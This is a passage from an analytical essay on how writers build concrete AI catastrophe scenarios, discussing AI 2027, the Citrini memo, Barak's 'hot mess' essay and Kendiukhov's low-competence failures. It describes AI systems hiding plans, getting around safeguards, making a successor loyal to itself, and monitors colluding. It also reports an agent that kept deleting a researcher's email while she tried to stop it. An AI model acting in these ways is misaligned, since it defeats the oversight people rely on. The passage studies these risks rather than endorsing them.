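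Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank four possible findings, with 1 as the most probable. "He killed an employee" got an average rank of 3.17. When they added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the rank improved to 2.90, even though he could have killed the employee for many other reasons. The fourth question on the specificity checklist asks why the deployer hands a decision over. A good answer makes the story easier to test, but also more believable than it should be.

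People are less likely to overrate the probability of a detailed description when they think in counts instead of percentages. When the psychologists asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had both had one and were over 55, 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did when the questions asked how many men out of 100. A writer could similarly ask readers to picture 1,000 possible futures. With the numbers above, 200 contain the catastrophe and about 34 follow the writer's story.

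### Several paths or one

Kaj Sotala proposed describing many routes to AI catastrophe instead of one. If any one of them would be enough, a critic has to address them all. Sotala sorted scenarios by how much power the AI gains, how capable it must be before it stops cooperating, where its abilities come from, how it becomes independent and how many systems there are. Choosing one option for each of these factors gives a scenario.

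His list of ways for AI to become independent is the most useful part for stories of slow failure. People might release an AI system for profit, for a crime, for ethical reasons, because they trust it, or because they are dying or otherwise desperate. A system could also become independent without being released. It might officially only advise a company, but if its advice has always been right, employees may not risk their jobs by ignoring it.

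A long list of routes makes the general claim harder to dismiss, but someone who wants to prevent the catastrophe will find it less helpful, because they need one story with its details filled in. When a reader asked what could be done, Sotala answered that there probably were measures, but they depended on how society and the technology turned out. He wrote that regulation might help if many companies used such systems to run their daily business, but it would have to get many details of that particular situation right.

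### Why few researchers write concrete stories

In 2021 a questioner asked Christiano why so little work described concretely how AI could lead to catastrophe. He guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so writers choose vaguer ones that might still describe reality. Nobody is sure what to do with a finished story. Any story written in a reasonable time will contain something that a reader with the right background can see is wrong, which is demoralising, especially if others use the mistake to attack the writer's whole view. The work is also slow and hard.

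Four years later a LessWrong user complained about the result. People who ask how exactly AI would kill everyone often hear that it doesn't matter, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen without knowing which moves he will play. If somebody suggests a method, such as tiny robots, and a critic explains why it wouldn't work, the critic is told they have missed the point. The user thought some ways of killing everyone must be easier than others, and that people could look for the easiest and try to block them. A commenter on the post thought gradual disempowerment was even harder to act on, because both its ending and the steps towards it were vague.

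Another commenter refused to describe methods at all because he wanted to keep them out of the training data of future language models. That concern is a sensible reason to withhold details about weapons, but it is much weaker for details such as who sets the rent.

Christiano is right that a complete story will almost certainly be wrong, but people can use its parts separately. A housing regulator who reads the Pinnacle story can ask landlords whether anyone can still set a rent by hand, even if the story's pension fund doesn't exist. Christiano also worries that experts will find mistakes. How much that matters depends on what happens after they find them, and three recent scenarios outside the three families give some evidence about that.

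### *AI 2027* and an invented company

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain automates its AI research, each of its systems helps build the next, and one of them eventually makes its successor loyal to itself. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the earlier scenario's date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the four years after he wrote it.

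OpenBrain is a fictional company that the group invented to avoid singling out a real one, but its role as the leading American developer of advanced AI is one that some real company must hold. The scenario's claims also had dates and numbers, so the group could check them the following February.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
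| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable claims was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had imagined AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. After the grading, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group calculated that this would instead happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Readers couldn't have judged the story late if it had said only that AI would "soon" automate research.

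The 65% is less reliable than it looks, partly because it is an average across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. The AI Futures Project considers computing power less important and prefers the lower figure. A study that came out after the scenario, by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, also found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The project had therefore set the starting point for one claim too high by overestimating how much AI was helping, which arguably made a year of real progress look too small.

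The error about rivals matters more for the plot than the error about bug-fixing. A company nine months ahead could stop for a long safety check and still lead, but a company one month ahead probably couldn't. One reader also pointed out that different companies now led in different areas, and asked which one the group thought was in the lead and how it could grade the claim without saying. Inventing a firm avoids accusing a real one, but somebody eventually has to decide which real firm to compare it with.

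The measurable claims concerned speed, money and computing power, not whether an AI system would deceive the company that built it, so a good score for pace is very little evidence that the ending is right. Slow failure stories could use the same method with different measures. The Pinnacle story, for example, jumps from a settlement in 2026 to a lost skill in 2035. A writer could add a prediction that somebody could check, such as that by 2028 Pinnacle's employees change fewer than one in twenty of the program's recommendations.

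### The Citrini memo and real companies

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story full of real companies, based on an idea by Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, in which US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, is 38% below its peak. Citrini called it a scenario and not a prediction.

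The trouble starts when AI becomes good at writing software. Companies tell their suppliers they could build the same product themselves, and the suppliers have to cut prices. ServiceNow charges for its workplace software by the user, so when a customer dismisses 15% of its staff, ServiceNow loses 15% of that customer's licences. In October 2026 ServiceNow reports slower growth, dismisses 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI. Dismissed office workers spend less, and other companies protect their profits as ServiceNow did. In September 2027 the software firm Zendesk fails to meet the terms of $5 billion in loans.

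ServiceNow would get a 3 on the checklist's first question because it is a real organisation, even though nothing in the ServiceNow passage had happened when Citrini wrote it. This is a weakness in the scale, because a made-up decision gets the same score as one from a court filing. Readers need the marks for documented, inferred and conjectured clauses to tell the two apart.

Naming real companies had consequences that naming invented ones couldn't have had. Shares in several of the companies fell within days, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. Linas's newsletter article *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* listed falls of 6.6% for DoorDash and nearly 13% for IBM. But in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith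 attributed IBM's fall instead to Anthropic's announcement that its models could handle the old programming language COBOL. Smith doubted that analysts had learned anything new about the companies from the memo, and suspected that traders took fright and sold whatever it mentioned.

Naming companies also let critics make good objections that they couldn't have made to a story about unnamed ones. Citrini wrote that AI would let anyone build a rival to DoorDash in weeks. Smith answered that copying the software had never been difficult, and that DoorDash makes money because it started early and already has the restaurants, drivers and customers.

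In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht, an economist who writes for the newsletter Economic Forces, accepted some of the company stories and thought the part about ServiceNow was well observed. But he objected that a few software companies are only a small part of an economy with 160 million workers and 6 million firms. A hospital, for instance, can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review.

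Albrecht used a numerical example to explain why people would still have work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person gives in an hour, AI has to give up as much coding as a person does in 10 hours. A person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for people to provide care even though AI is better at both jobs. The example is correct, but it shows only that people would have something useful to do, not that the work would pay enough to live on. Albrecht grants that wages might fall.

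He also attacked "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that never circulates through the economy. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, so if workers get less, the owners of capital get more, and they spend or invest it. This argument refutes the idea of Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out the recession that Citrini puts in 2027, because output itself falls in that part of the story.

*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, compared the memo with current data. It put unemployment at 4.28% and reported that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. It also listed five conditions that a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of workers, no help from government budgets, almost nowhere to invest the profits and no limit on computing power. A reader can multiply the probabilities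 of these conditions, as in the example at the start of this section, although a milder crisis might not need all five.

The low unemployment rate was weaker evidence against Citrini's story than it seemed, because the headline rate in the story stays stable throughout 2026. The advertisements for engineers fit the story less well, but in the story they don't fall sharply until November and December. The first exact figures in the memo are for October 2026, when job openings drop below 5.5 million. Until then, readers could check only the general direction, and the summer's news supported both sides. On 5 June, Axios (2026) reported a surprise jobs boom and told the "doomers" they were wrong. A month later, Rugaber (2026), in *Economy disappoints with half as many jobs created in June*, reported only 57,000 new jobs and downward revisions for April and May. Unemployment fell to 4.2%, but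 mainly because people had left the labour force, according to KPMG's *June 2026 jobs report* (2026).

Citrini didn't treat the story as a forecast. In June, its *Macro Memo* (2026) described the US economy as strong and said the firm was still optimistic about it over the medium term. The story's unemployment rate of 10.2% sounds calculated, but Smith pointed out that the story uses no explicit model of the economy, so nobody can see which assumptions lead to the crash. Its detail is all about companies, with very little on how changes in them affect the whole economy.

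An explicit model can also produce alarming results. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, models AI that learns from workers and then displaces some of them. With values fitted to US data, productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of the job losses in the first five years. The model names no companies, but an economist who dislikes the result can find and change the assumption that causes it.

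Christiano had worried that experts would spot mistakes in a concrete story, and they did so within days of the Citrini memo's publication. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* mentions Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a correct answer is to publish a wrong one. A vaguer memo would probably have drawn fewer corrections and upset fewer shareholders.

### Barak's story without a date

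Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026. He sorted the ways AI could turn out very badly into five groups: misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand, and a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. He guesses that if AI does turn out very badly, it will be through a hot mess. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the parties had intended.

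His outline of a hot mess uses real governments and unnamed companies. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies keep it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and the security services. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

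The outline shows how a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful models is an obvious response to terrorism, but in this story it creates the secrecy that frightens China. Barak works for a company that sells access to such models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. A government could also restrict models more openly than the one in his story does. Still, the story describes the government's decision specifically enough for readers to argue about it.

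Nobody can grade the essay as the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, because Barak says that "2030" could just as well be 2035 or 2040. The essay's testable claim is about present systems. Barak thinks their failures are *bounded*, meaning that a model may misunderstand a task or cheat at it, but doesn't pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. If he's right, one AI system can monitor another, and adding monitors catches more failures, which wouldn't happen if the monitors were colluding.

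An experiment could therefore count against Barak's claim if it found systems with different instructions cooperating on an aim nobody gave them. He reports no such experiment. He supports the claim with his own impression of current models and the argument that they can already carry out long plans, as when an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. That result shows the model could plan but leaves open what else a model might plan, and Barak himself says scheming could emerge as models improve. He does tell readers what to watch for, which most stories of slow failure leave out.

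### What detail can hide

A detailed story draws attention to what it describes, so readers can miss an assumption it leaves unstated. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) argues that many well-known AI scenarios, including *AI 2027*, assume that the people watching the AI are reasonably good at their jobs. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) These scenarios describe at length how the AI hides its plans and gets around safeguards, but it has to be that clever only because of this assumption.

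Two past incidents give some reason to doubt that. Kendiukhov recalls a mistake at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal in training, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment research connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages while she tried to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.

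He suggests plainer stories that don't require an especially intelligent AI. In one, a minister calls a lab and tells it to switch off a safety filter because the filter is hurting the country's industry. In another, a company rejects a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs.

One commenter reported that Kokotajlo disagrees that the US government in *AI 2027* is competent. A more serious objection is that a civilisation too careless to control moderately capable AI might also be too careless to keep building it. Incompetence makes accidents more likely, but not obviously a permanent loss of control. One reader imagined an internet so full of scams and faulty code that chip factories and research laboratories stopped working, which would be a disaster but would leave survivors.

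Christiano's 2021 story also features a society that responds well, but he said he had made it more competent than he expected the real one to be. The story about Pinnacle makes the same assumption without that warning. Its city council notices the problem and orders a repair, which is why the writer needed a pension fund. A version in which the council never noticed would need neither the order nor the pension fund, and it would be duller but more likely to come true.

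### A role, an invented firm or a real one

A role such as "a large landlord" is usually enough when anyone in the same position would do much the same. It also suits most claims about the future, since a writer can say what large landlords are likely to do in 2035 without knowing which of them will still exist. The role has to be narrow enough to show who could reverse the decision, and "companies" is too broad for that. A real name that doesn't affect the plot, such as Amazon in Christiano's story, adds nothing to the role.

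An invented firm is better than a real one when the story depends on private conversations, a series of decisions by the same people, or serious wrongdoing that no record supports. It lets the writer show a board arguing about its software without making up quotes for real directors. The writer should say which real firms the invented one stands for and how a reader could recognise them, as the AI Futures Project partly did with OpenBrain. An invented name alone doesn't help much if the company isn't the deployer, as with Critch's CoinMart.

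A story should name a real firm when records show that the firm handed over the decision, or when no other firm could easily take its place. Pinnacle meets the first condition and RealPage the second. The story should normally use the real name only for what the records show, since "a large landlord" works just as well after that. Pinnacle's settlement is on record, but writing that Pinnacle has forgotten how to set rents by 2035 accuses a real company of something that hasn't happened, and a reader who knows the company may spend the rest of the story defending it.
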